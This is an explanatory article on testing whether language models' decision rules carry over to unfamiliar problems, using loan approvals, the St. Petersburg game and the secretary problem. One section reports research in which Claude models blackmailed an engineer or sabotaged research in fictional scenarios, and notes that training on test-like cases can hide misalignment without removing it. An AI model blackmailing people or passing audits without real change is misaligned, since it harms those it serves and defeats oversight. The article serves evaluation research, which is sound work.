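# Testing whether language models' decision rules generalise from familiar to unfamiliar problems

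## Decision rules, shortcuts and distribution shift

Language models now make decisions such as approving payments, setting stock orders, choosing when to stop searching, and picking out cases that a person ought to see. A model that does this work well may have learned a general rule, which will carry over to new problems, or a shortcut that happens to fit the problems it has met so far. To find out which, a tester compares the model's errors on problems like those it learned from with its errors on problems that differ in a controlled way. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size, because a model that orders too much stock needs the opposite correction from one that orders too little.

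### One loan desk, two rules

Take an assistant at a bank that reads applications for small loans. It can approve a loan on its own authority or refer the application to a loan officer. One particular application, with its numbers, its wording and those two actions filled in, is an *instance*. The assistant's *decision policy* is the mapping from instances to actions that its behaviour shows, whether or not it could state that mapping. The *optimal decision* is the action that is best under the bank's objective and the information available to the assistant. (So an approval can be optimal and still end in a default. That is bad luck, and no mark against the policy.)

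Suppose a referral costs the bank $50 of the officer's time, a wrong approval costs $500, and the officer never makes a mistake. If the borrower will repay with probability *p*, approving costs (1 − *p*) × $500 on average. The assistant should therefore refer whenever this exceeds $50, which happens when *p* is below 90%.

An assistant could do this sum each time, or it could use a *heuristic*, a simple rule that works on some instances and fails on others, such as referring everyone with a credit score below 680. Suppose the two methods happened to give the same decisions for the bank's past applicants, because everyone at 680 or above had a more than 90% chance of repaying and everyone below 680 had a less than 90% chance. Those past applicants are the *reference distribution*, the population that defines what counts as familiar. New applications from the same population, which the assistant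 did not see in training, are *in-distribution* (ID). Applications from a population that differs in some stated way are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

| Application | Credit score | Chance of repayment | Cost of a wrong approval | Expected-cost rule | Score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 760 | 97% | $500 | approve | approve |
| ID | 700 | 93% | $500 | approve | approve |
| ID | 660 | 86% | $500 | refer | refer |
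| ID | 610 | 74% | $500 | refer | refer |
| OOD: newcomer with a short credit history | 640 | 95% | $500 | approve | refer |
| OOD: applicant who has just lost a job | 760 | 80% | $500 | refer | approve |
| OOD: much larger loan | 760 | 97% | $5,000 | refer | approve |

Both rules score 100% on the four familiar applications, so accuracy there can't show which rule the model uses. Testing on four thousand in-distribution applications would not help, because both rules would still score 100% as long as credit score and risk move together in the reference distribution.

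The rules lead to different decisions on the unfamiliar applications. The score rule sends the newcomer to an officer unnecessarily and wrongly approves the other two applicants. A tester would therefore call an assistant that follows this rule overcautious if the unfamiliar set held only newcomers, but reckless if it held only people who had just lost their jobs.

### How good scores hide bad rules

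*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word *shortcut* for decision rules like the credit-score cutoff, which do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Its toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore sort these pictures perfectly, based on shape, the number of white pixels or position. The network had learned position, and its performance dropped to random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between position and category.

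A different test, with shapes of random size, would have ruled out pixel-counting but not the position rule. An unfamiliar test set can only distinguish between rules that give different answers on it. A good OOD score can therefore be misleading, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that high performance on unfamiliar data may happen by accident.

Nothing in the star-and-moon pictures favoured shape over position, and this problem is common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good scores on held-out familiar data. They examined systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In all of them, arbitrary choices such as the random seed changed how the predictor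 behaved under stress tests without changing its score on familiar data, so the rule a model learns can depend on chance details of the training run.

Planetary orbits provide a starker example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, rather than Newton's law. A comparison model with direct access to masses, positions and velocities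 yielded the correct law every time.

One can object that this extra training measures how the model learns a new task, and only indirectly the rule it used for the old one. In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about rules. They changed how the network received positions, added noise in training, and then varied how many past positions it was given. With a long history, the network predicted the orbit by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it predicted the orbit from forces, as Newton did. These small networks were trained only on orbits, so the results show that a model can score almost perfectly with the wrong rule, but not how often large language models do.

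For large models, the closest evidence comes from the St. Petersburg game, a gambling puzzle in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the game to 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. At the more random of two sampling settings, 26 of the 28 gave a finite price, with a median of $10, which looks like ordinary human caution. When the researchers capped the game at 20 tosses, which lowers the expected prize to $21, 26 of the 28 gave prices in line with that expected value.

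The capped game cannot be worth more than the original, so a cautious bidder would offer the same or less for it. Many of the models offered more, so a steady attitude to risk does not explain the $10 figure. The models may have learned the answer people usually give to a famous puzzle, though the experiment does not identify the cause. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and newer models, or the same ones with it switched on, could behave differently.

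### What can change: the inputs or the right answer

*Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Earlier work on it mostly concerned prediction. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tumour detection at a hospital absent from the training data, and found that standard training did substantially worse OOD than ID. (They selected datasets on which the shift did harm, so the ten are no guide to how often it does.)

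Surveys distinguish several types of distribution shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write *X* for the input and *Y* for the right output. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the right output for a given input, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. In *concept shift*, which they call semantic shift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes, whether or not the inputs do. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds *label shift*, in which the proportions of right answers change but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same.

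At the loan desk, an influx of applicants with short credit histories is a covariate shift. The mix of applicants changes, but the correct action for any given application stays the same. If the bank starts to lose ten times as much on every bad loan and doesn't tell the assistant, that is a concept shift, because the correct action for the same application changes from approval to referral.

No policy, however general, could get the second case right from the text alone, so a mistake there is not evidence of a shortcut. If the application states the new loss, the assistant's input changes and it has a fair chance to respond. Testers who want to infer the rule from errors should therefore state the changed stakes in the instance.

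The textbook definition of concept shift also fails to cover some inputs, because it compares the right answer for an input before and after the shift, and some inputs appear only after it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when new inputs fall outside the range of the reference data, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values. Their alternative pairs each new input mostly with nearby old ones and compares the right answers across the pairs. Having an explicit objective removes part of this difficulty in decision problems, since the bank can work out what it should do with a $5,000 loss even if it has never faced one. But the bank still needs to estimate the chance of repayment, and past data may not be enough to do that for an applicant unlike any before.

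### Errors with a direction and a price

Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, which suits ordinary question answering but not decisions, where some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a wrong approval costs a bank $5,000 and a referral costs $50. Two assistants each make ten mistakes in 100 applications, so both are 90% accurate. One refers ten borrowers who each had a 99.5% chance of repaying, and the other approves ten who each had an 80% chance. *Regret* is the expected loss beyond that of the optimal decisions. It is $250 for the first assistant and $9,500 for the second.

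Regret measures how much worse a decision is than the optimal one, but not the direction of the error. To measure direction, the tester needs *signed bias*, the average of the model's decision minus the optimal decision, with the positive direction fixed in advance. *Bias drift* has no settled definition in the research literature, but a workable one is signed bias on the OOD set minus signed bias on the ID set.

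The other peculiarity of decisions is that the right action can change when only the stakes do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, whose test material includes 20,000 real loan applications, prove that a decision-maker with accurate probabilities minimises cost by escalating to a human whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. With the invented figures above, that gives 90% when a wrong approval costs $500 and 99% when it costs $5,000. The borrower is the same person in both cases. (The eight models they tested behaved as if they had widely different thresholds.)

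A similar calculation applies to quiz questions when the model may decline to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure when the penalty is 1, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their scores after penalties became sharply negative on the harder question sets, but their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed, so a tester who looked only at those two measures would have missed the problem.

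Models can be too cautious as well as too bold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) reports that models declined only 6–42% of questions in a setting where declining was always best, but also declined some questions where even a random guess would have had a positive expected score. Results about thresholds should not be assumed to hold for models that were not tested, because *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models differ in which risk signals they respond to and in how flexibly they adjust.

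### Why the test matters for alignment

Developers who train a model to behave safely face the same problem as the loan desk, but with higher stakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models would sometimes blackmail an engineer or sabotage research when a fictional scenario gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they trained the model on responses in which the assistant reasoned more openly about its ethics and values.

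Training on scenarios like the test nearly solved the problem by that measure, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The researchers got a better result with a much smaller dataset (3 million tokens, or word fragments, compared with as many as 85 million) in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Although this dataset hardly resembled the original test, training on it worked as well on that test and better on an older version of the audits.

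Claude could have scored 3% either by learning to recognise this type of scenario or by learning what is wrong with blackmail, and the experiment does not show which happened. It does show that once developers train a model on cases like the test, the test becomes familiar and a low score is much weaker evidence. Kutasov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

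The researchers also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this sort, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker because the two models also differ in other ways. The experiments mainly used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

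Making the advice data unlike the test was also not enough by itself for the data to work. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles for it, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, not far below its starting level.

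## Deciding which problems count as familiar

A problem is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference distribution, which the tester needs to name. For example, if a bank fine-tunes a language model on data from established customers, a new customer's loan application is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. The same application may be ID relative to the model's pretraining data, which could include many such cases.

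A problem can be in-distribution (ID) relative to one set of examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to another. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Navigate, a puzzle in the public BIG-Bench collection of reasoning tasks. The model reads a list of moves and decides whether they lead back to the start. The researchers gave the small open model Qwen3-4B three solved examples, all with the answer "yes", and then a new list that went four steps north, two south, three east and one west. These moves do not lead back, but the model answered "yes". After the researchers trained it to work out general rules from examples, it tracked the coordinates and answered "no". The new list was ID relative to the fine-tuning set, which included Navigate, but OOD relative to the three examples in the prompt,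 because none of them had its combination of moves or its answer.

### A fine-tuning set

Testers can be most certain which problems are in-distribution (ID) and which are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they choose the fine-tuning data themselves, because they know what it contains. Comparing results on the two sets then shows how far the effects of fine-tuning carry over. However, a model that succeeds on the OOD set may have had the rule before fine-tuning. The comparison also cannot show whether a lower OOD score is due to unfamiliarity or difficulty.

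Running the original model on both sets helps with both difficulties. When Wang and colleagues had untrained Qwen3-4B answer directly from three examples, it got 29% of the ID problems right and 53% of the OOD problems. The "unfamiliar" tasks were simply easier for it. After training, the same way of asking gave 41% and 56%. Someone who saw only the later scores might conclude that the model generalised superbly, but training had added 12 points on the familiar tasks and 2 on the unfamiliar ones. (When the model had to write down a rule before answering, the gains were 35 and 25 points, so the amount that carried over also depended on how the researchers asked.)

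### Examples in the prompt

A tester who can't fine-tune a model can still choose the examples in its prompt, then ask about new cases from the same population and from a different one. This method takes little compute, works on closed models, and can show whether the model's answers follow a rule that holds beyond the examples.

A few examples are not enough to identify the population they came from. Three example walks that all end at the start are consistent with every walk doing so, which would make "yes" a sensible guess. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to copying from the most similar example, but a model that had concluded that the answer is always "yes" would have made the same mistake. The tester should therefore define the reference distribution as the procedure that generated the examples, and make sure that the examples include both "yes" and "no" answers.

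Good answers are hard to interpret too, because the model may have ignored the examples and used something it learned in pretraining. Asking the same questions without the examples gives some idea of how much the examples contributed.

### Pretraining data that outsiders cannot inspect

When people say that a model has never seen a problem before, most of them probably mean that the problem was not in its pretraining data. But they know less about that data than about any other reference distribution. One solution is to train a model from scratch on known data, though this limits researchers to a toy model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers could then add typos to a chosen share of the words and be fairly sure that the result was out of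 distribution.

Researchers usually have to guess which problems are familiar or unfamiliar to a large pretrained model. A problem that looks unusual may well be in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could check Olmo 3's training data because its developers publish it. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that share little wording with a test problem but provide enough information to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in a CodeForces test set. They searched all of the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data, so the true CodeForces figure is probably higher. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

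A textbook instance, however, may be so familiar that the model has memorised the usual answer. The finite prices that models gave for the St. Petersburg game raised this suspicion. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for it in other classic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people reject about 16% of offers. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 leaves the responder with more points than accepting it.

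Bin Tareaf gave a fixed schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points, to twelve open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Only the one model trained for extended reasoning set its threshold at 40, as the new payoffs required. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold in either game. Another had a threshold only in the altered game and set it at the typical human value, which looks like recall. The three models without a threshold do not seem to have responded systematically to the offers, so failure on the altered game does not prove memorisation. Larger models might well do better.

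A separate probe tested whether each model could name the game from its instructions. This check is useful, but a model can recognise a game without relying on training text about that game.

When familiarity is judged against the pretraining data, comparing a model's performance on original and altered problems can show that its behaviour depends on a particular change, but not that the altered problems fall outside its training data. A low error rate on the altered problems is just as hard to interpret. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes. Testers would therefore do better to call the two sets "standard" and "altered" than "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

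### Keeping the sets apart

A tester who wants an OOD test should hold out a whole group of problems, such as a task, a domain or a framing, because randomly chosen rows can be too similar to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been specific to MuSR, although the puzzles are a weak control because the model scored close to chance on them. The unseen half was a fair ID test but would have been a very misleading OOD test.

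Groups also matter when splitting the ID set into training and test data. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *When History Lies* from conversations between customers and an airline or retail assistant. At each decision point, the model must either call a software function with exactly the right details or reply in words. Each decision appears in several versions because the benchmark mainly tests whether misleading entries earlier in the conversation cause the model to make mistakes. One conversation can also supply several decisions. If the researchers had shuffled the rows before splitting them, the same customer and reservation number could have appeared in both training and test data.

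They avoided this by assigning whole conversations before they generated any of the misleading versions:

1. If the final correct call in a conversation used one of six held-out functions, such as the one that changes the passengers on a reservation, the conversation went to the OOD set.
2. They divided the remaining conversations among training, validation and ID test sets, aiming for 70%, 10% and 20%.
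3. Every instance made from a conversation stayed in the set to which that conversation belonged.
4. A last check confirmed that no conversation appeared in two sets, and that no held-out function was ever the correct call in the training, validation or ID test data.

This produced 9,901 instances for training, 2,375 for the ID test and 600 for the OOD test. The six functions were held out only in the sense that none of them was the right answer during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data did include related functions with similar interfaces, and the last check would not catch a held-out function that was merely listed among the available tools. The OOD test therefore covers new functions of a familiar kind.

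The scores for Qwen3-1.7B on the misleading versions again show the value of testing the original model:

| Qwen3-1.7B | ID: required calls made correctly | OOD: required calls made correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58% | 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct actions | 34% | 25% |
| Oracle-OPD, the researchers' own method | 91% | 74% |

Oracle-OPD, in which a teacher model that sees a reliable summary of the conversation guides a student that sees the misleading one, left the wider gap between ID and OOD. It was also far better on both. Its gain over the original model was 33 points on familiar functions and 12 on new ones, so roughly a third of the improvement carried over. Ordinary fine-tuning made this small model reluctant to call any function at all. (The 8B version did not have this problem. Its score on the held-out functions only slipped from 82% to 80%.)

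All 600 instances in the OOD set require a function call, so the set can't be used to measure how often a model calls functions when it shouldn't. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in the direction of errors. On the ID set, the original 1.7B model correctly made no call in only 36% of the cases that needed none, and there is no way to tell whether it made unnecessary calls as often with the new functions. Both sets need to include cases that require a call and cases that don't.

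Finally, testers should report how much overlap remains. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models have at most 5% overlap with one of its OOD image collections. This is only indirect evidence about closed models. Where the training data are available, matching strings of text is not enough, because the standard filters caught so few of the reworded duplicates in Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched for training items with similar meaning and had a language model judge whether each one revealed the solution.

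### Degrees of distance

OOD sets vary in how unfamiliar they are. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups 44 BIG-Bench tasks, divided into 356 subtasks, into six broad categories such as logic and spatial reasoning. Its ID test uses new examples of the subtasks in the training set. Its OOD test uses examples that differ clearly from the training set in source, format or the ability they require. Deciding what counts as a clear difference takes a good deal of judgment.

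Wang and colleagues, who trained on this benchmark, describe three finer levels, which hold out subtasks, whole tasks or whole categories. They measured distance by the Jaccard similarity between the abilities that the held-out and training problems require (the number of abilities both sets require, divided by the number that at least one requires). The similarity fell from 0.74 for held-out subtasks to 0.51 for tasks and 0.29 for categories. They also tried to predict the untrained model's accuracy on held-out problems from its accuracy on familiar ones. The R² of these predictions was 0.91 for new examples of familiar subtasks, 0.68 for held-out subtasks, 0.38 for tasks and 0.15 for categories.

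Testing at several levels of distance is more informative than testing at one, because any single OOD set may be odd in a way unrelated to distance. If errors grow steadily with each level, distance becomes a more plausible explanation, provided that the problems do not also get steadily harder for the original model.

The study's specific numbers warrant some caution because four of the five task types it presents as OOD in one analysis also appear in its list of ID tasks, and it reports holding out seven categories from a benchmark that defines six. BIG-Bench is also public, so none of these levels measures how far a problem is from the model's pretraining data.

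### Does the shift matter to a learner?

Two sets of problems can differ in ways that don't affect what a model needs to learn. One check is to train one model on familiar problems and a second on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, then test both on the same new OOD problems. The test is equally difficult for both models, so any difference in their performance should come from the training data.

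Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real prompts sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 to define 192 pairs of familiar (in-distribution, ID) and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, OOD) data. The two sides of each pair differed by date, type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light use) or location. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on the ID side of each pair, and trained a comparison model on the OOD side. GPT-4o then judged which of the two gave the better answer to 100 OOD prompts. The researchers also measured the similarity of the two sets of prompts with MAUVE, a score that averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same data and falls towards 0 as texts diverge.

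| What separated the data | Similarity (MAUVE) | ID-trained model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, a "73% average loss", means that the ID-trained model lost an average of 73% of these contests, not that its performance fell by 73%. A judge picks the better answer but doesn't rate how much better it is or whether either answer is right, so these results don't include a measure like signed bias or regret.

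Measured similarity between prompts was also a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. The ID-trained model lost about twice as often in the comparisons by user type as in those by date, even though prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different dates. The design may explain some of this difference. In the comparisons by date, the other model was trained on everything up to the test period, including the earlier months used to train the ID-trained model, so the two models had more in common.

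I would put more weight on a missing control.

The study did not compare two models trained on separate samples of the same data, so it is unclear how lopsided the results would have been without any shift. The researchers also split the data by prompt rather than by user. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so the rival may have trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts, which would exaggerate its advantage.

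A bank could run a cleaner version because it can work out the best decision for each application without a judge. It would train one assistant on established customers and another on newcomers, then test both on newcomers neither had seen. If both refer too many of them, the applications may just be hard to assess, but if only the first does, the shift from established customers to newcomers is affecting its decisions. Training a third assistant on a separate sample of established customers would show how much two assistants differ by chance.

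## Building unfamiliar problems with a known best decision

Loan applications have a best decision that a tester can calculate, but real prompts from users rarely do. A tester who writes the unfamiliar problems can make sure that they all have one, and can pick those on which a shortcut and a general rule lead to different actions. The construction has four steps:

1. Write a generator, a program that takes settings such as the size of a loan and returns an instance together with its optimal decision.
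2. List the rules that the model might have learned, and write each one as a program that turns an instance into an action.
3. Run all the rules on a large batch of instances, and find the settings at which rules that agree on the ID set give different actions.
4. Sample the OOD set from those settings. Add some instances on which the rules still agree, to check that the model can handle the new problems at all.

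### Writing the generator

The tester needs to control the generator's settings directly. Many test environments for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, vary only with a random seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that with these environments, researchers can choose how many levels to train on but can't easily measure how changing one factor affects a program's performance. It recommends that researchers set the factors they want to study and generate the rest randomly.

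A generator also needs checks. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, had a language model write generators for planning puzzles and tested the output automatically. They separate *legality constraints*, which every instance must meet (no block can sit on itself), from *subset constraints*, which select instances for a particular purpose (all the blocks start on the table). A tester can use the same legality constraints for the ID and OOD sets and change only the subset constraints. The researchers also measured variety, because a generator could otherwise return the same valid puzzle every time.

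Such checks show that an instance is legal, but the tester still needs to know the best decision. One way to find it is to solve the problem. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) used optimal or near-optimal policies for synthetic tasks to produce training examples and to measure how far a fine-tuned model fell short of those policies.

A tester can also choose the best decision first and then build a problem to match it. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, prescribe a policy for a control problem and then construct a system for which that policy is optimal. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses the same approach to generate each environment with a certificate of its optimum, so researchers can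 measure regret directly instead of ranking programs against each other. The same method is much simpler for the loan desk. If a referral costs $50 and the tester wants the assistant to refer anyone with less than a 96% chance of repaying, the cost of a wrong approval must be $1,250.

### The secretary problem

In the classic secretary problem, an employer interviews *n* candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer sees only how each candidate ranks against the earlier ones, and wants to hire the single best. The optimal rule is to skip the first *r* candidates and then accept the first one who is better than everyone before. Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, gives the chance of success as

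P(*n*, *r*) = (*r*/*n*) × [1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1)].

The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position, so each position has probability 1/*n*. If the best candidate is in position *i*, after the first *r*, the employer reaches them only if the best of the previous *i* − 1 candidates was among those skipped, because otherwise the employer has already hired someone. This has probability *r*/(*i* − 1). Multiplying it by 1/*n* and summing over all positions after the first *r* gives the formula.

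After skipping *r* of *n* candidates, skipping one more helps as long as 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1) is greater than 1. With 20 candidates, the sum that starts at 1/7 is 1.10 and the sum that starts at 1/8 is 0.95, so the optimal number to skip is 7. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the same value in its list of these numbers, *A054404*. With 100 candidates, the sum that starts at 1/37 is 1.003 and the sum that starts at 1/38 is 0.976, so the optimal number is 37.

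Suppose a tester has fine-tuned a model on searches with 20 candidates. The model might have memorised "skip 7", or it might have learned to skip 37% of the candidates, rounded to a whole number, or to skip until only 13 are left. All three rules mean skipping 7 of 20 candidates, so searches of that length can't distinguish them. With 100 candidates, they mean skipping 7, 37 and 87, and their chances of success are 19%, 37% and 12%.

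The two rules still hire the same person in some searches with 100 candidates. This happens when the best of the first 37 candidates is among the first 7, which is the case in 19% (7/37) of random orders. The tester can avoid the problem by asking about a single decision at a chosen point, such as "You have interviewed 14 of 100 candidates. The 15th is the best so far. Do you accept or continue?"

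| A new best candidate appears | Chance of success if accepted | Chance if skipped, with best play afterwards | Best action | "Skip 7" | "Skip 37%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID: 3rd of 20 | 15% | 38% | continue | continue | continue |
| ID: 10th of 20 | 50% | 36% | accept | accept | accept |
| OOD: 15th of 100 | 15% | 37% | continue | accept | continue |
| OOD: 5th of 10 | 50% | 37% | accept | continue | accept |

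The shorter search distinguishes a model that has memorised "skip 7" from one that accepts too readily. With 100 candidates, both would accept too early. With 10 candidates, the optimal number to skip is 3, so a model that skips 7 would wait too long, while one that accepts too readily would still accept too early. Errors on the longer and shorter searches could cancel out in an average, so the tester should report them separately.

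### Choosing instances on which the rules disagree

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. The *priority heuristic* is a simple rule for choosing between gambles. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) reports that the study that introduced the heuristic compared it with established theories, but that the heuristic and one of those theories made the same prediction on 89% of the choices. The heuristic's performance dropped sharply once other researchers used more choices on which the two differed.

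When there are several candidate rules, it is hard to tell by eye which problems will separate them. Jekel and colleagues calculate what each rule predicts for each problem, measure the distance between each pair of predictions, and rank the problems by average distance. They then take problems from the top of the list and check that, for each pair of rules, at least one of these problems separates the two well. The check matters because a problem with a high average distance can still fail to separate the two rules the tester cares about most.

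To test the method, the researchers simulated people who each followed one of five strategies but made the wrong choice 10–25% of the time. They identified the right strategy from choices alone 76% of the time when problems were selected to make the strategies disagree, and 42% of the time when problems were sampled randomly. Adding decision times and confidence ratings raised these figures to 93% and 89%, so richer measurements can make up for much of the harm from poorly chosen problems.

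The tester can only choose among the listed rules, but a model may follow a rule that nobody thought of or combine several. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' answers as weighted combinations of simple cues, and notes that this does not uniquely identify the computation inside the model. If none of the listed rules fits the errors well, the tester should add new rules and generate new instances on which the rules lead to different decisions.

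A test set made up of problems on which the decision rules disagree exaggerates how often the choice of rule matters. A model could fail every problem in the set and still do well in practice if the rules rarely disagree on the problems it is given there. Estimating its error rate in practice requires a separate random sample of those problems.

### Features to change

The tester also has to decide what to change. Some features alter the best decision and others leave it alone:

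| Feature | Example | Does the best decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter range | A wrong approval costs $5,000 instead of $500 | Only for borrowers with between a 90% and a 99% chance of repaying |
| Horizon | 100 candidates instead of 20 | Yes, the number to skip rises from 7 to 37 |
| Probability family | Candidates' scores follow a skewed distribution instead of an even one | No, if the employer sees only ranks, but it can if the scores are visible |
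| Payoff structure | Hiring any of the best three counts as a success | Yes, with 100 candidates the best cutoff falls from 37 to 26 |
| Framing | "Reject 63 of 100" instead of "keep 37 of 100" | No |
| Subject matter | Flats to rent instead of job candidates | No, if the same rules apply |

It is worth varying both features that change the best decision and features that don't. A model that always skips 7 would pass every test in which the best decision stays the same, because it ignores everything in the problem, including the wording and subject. A model that changes its answer whenever the problem looks different could, by luck, pass some of the tests in which the best decision changes.

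The probability family shows why the tester should check each entry instead of relying on intuition. Seong (2025), in *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, points out that when only ranks are visible, the distribution of the underlying scores does not affect the optimal rule. In simulations with 100 candidates, the classic rule found the best one about 37% of the time whether the scores were uniform, normal or exponential. The success rate fell to 31% when each score depended partly on the previous one. The candidates then no longer arrived in random order, so the classic rule may no longer have been optimal.

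Changing the payoffs is particularly useful with pretrained models. The "37% rule" is famous, so a model that skips the first 37 of 100 candidates may be recalling it. If choosing any of the best three candidates counts as success, *Some variations of the secretary problem* (2026) gives 26 as the best cutoff, with a 60% chance of success. Skipping 37 would still succeed about 57% of the time. A tester who recorded only wins and losses would need thousands of searches to tell the two rules apart, because their success rates are so close. Recording the model's decisions about candidates in positions 27 to 37 would require far fewer observations.

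The cutoff of 26 is the best only for rules that accept nothing but a new best candidate, and a more flexible rule can do better. If the 99th candidate is the second best so far, they are certain to be in the top three, but someone waiting for a new best would reject them and have at most a 3% chance of getting a top-three candidate. The tester should either say that the optimum is limited to one kind of rule or work out the full solution backwards from the last candidate.

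Framing and subject matter can accidentally change the problem. People looking for a flat can sometimes go back to one they saw earlier, so a model might reasonably assume this is allowed unless the instructions rule it out.

When the best decision does change, the model needs to see what has changed, such as the new stakes at the loan desk. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a single policy should be optimal on all the training and test problems, though the best *action* can vary as long as the input determines it. Their example is a simulated robot that can sense the position and speed of its joints but not gravity. Adding the strength of gravity to the input solves the problem, and access to past readings may be enough. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025)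 warns that a benchmark that ignores the principle may measure memorisation. In a secretary problem, the prompt should therefore state how many candidates there are and what counts as a success.

### Inside, outside and between familiar values

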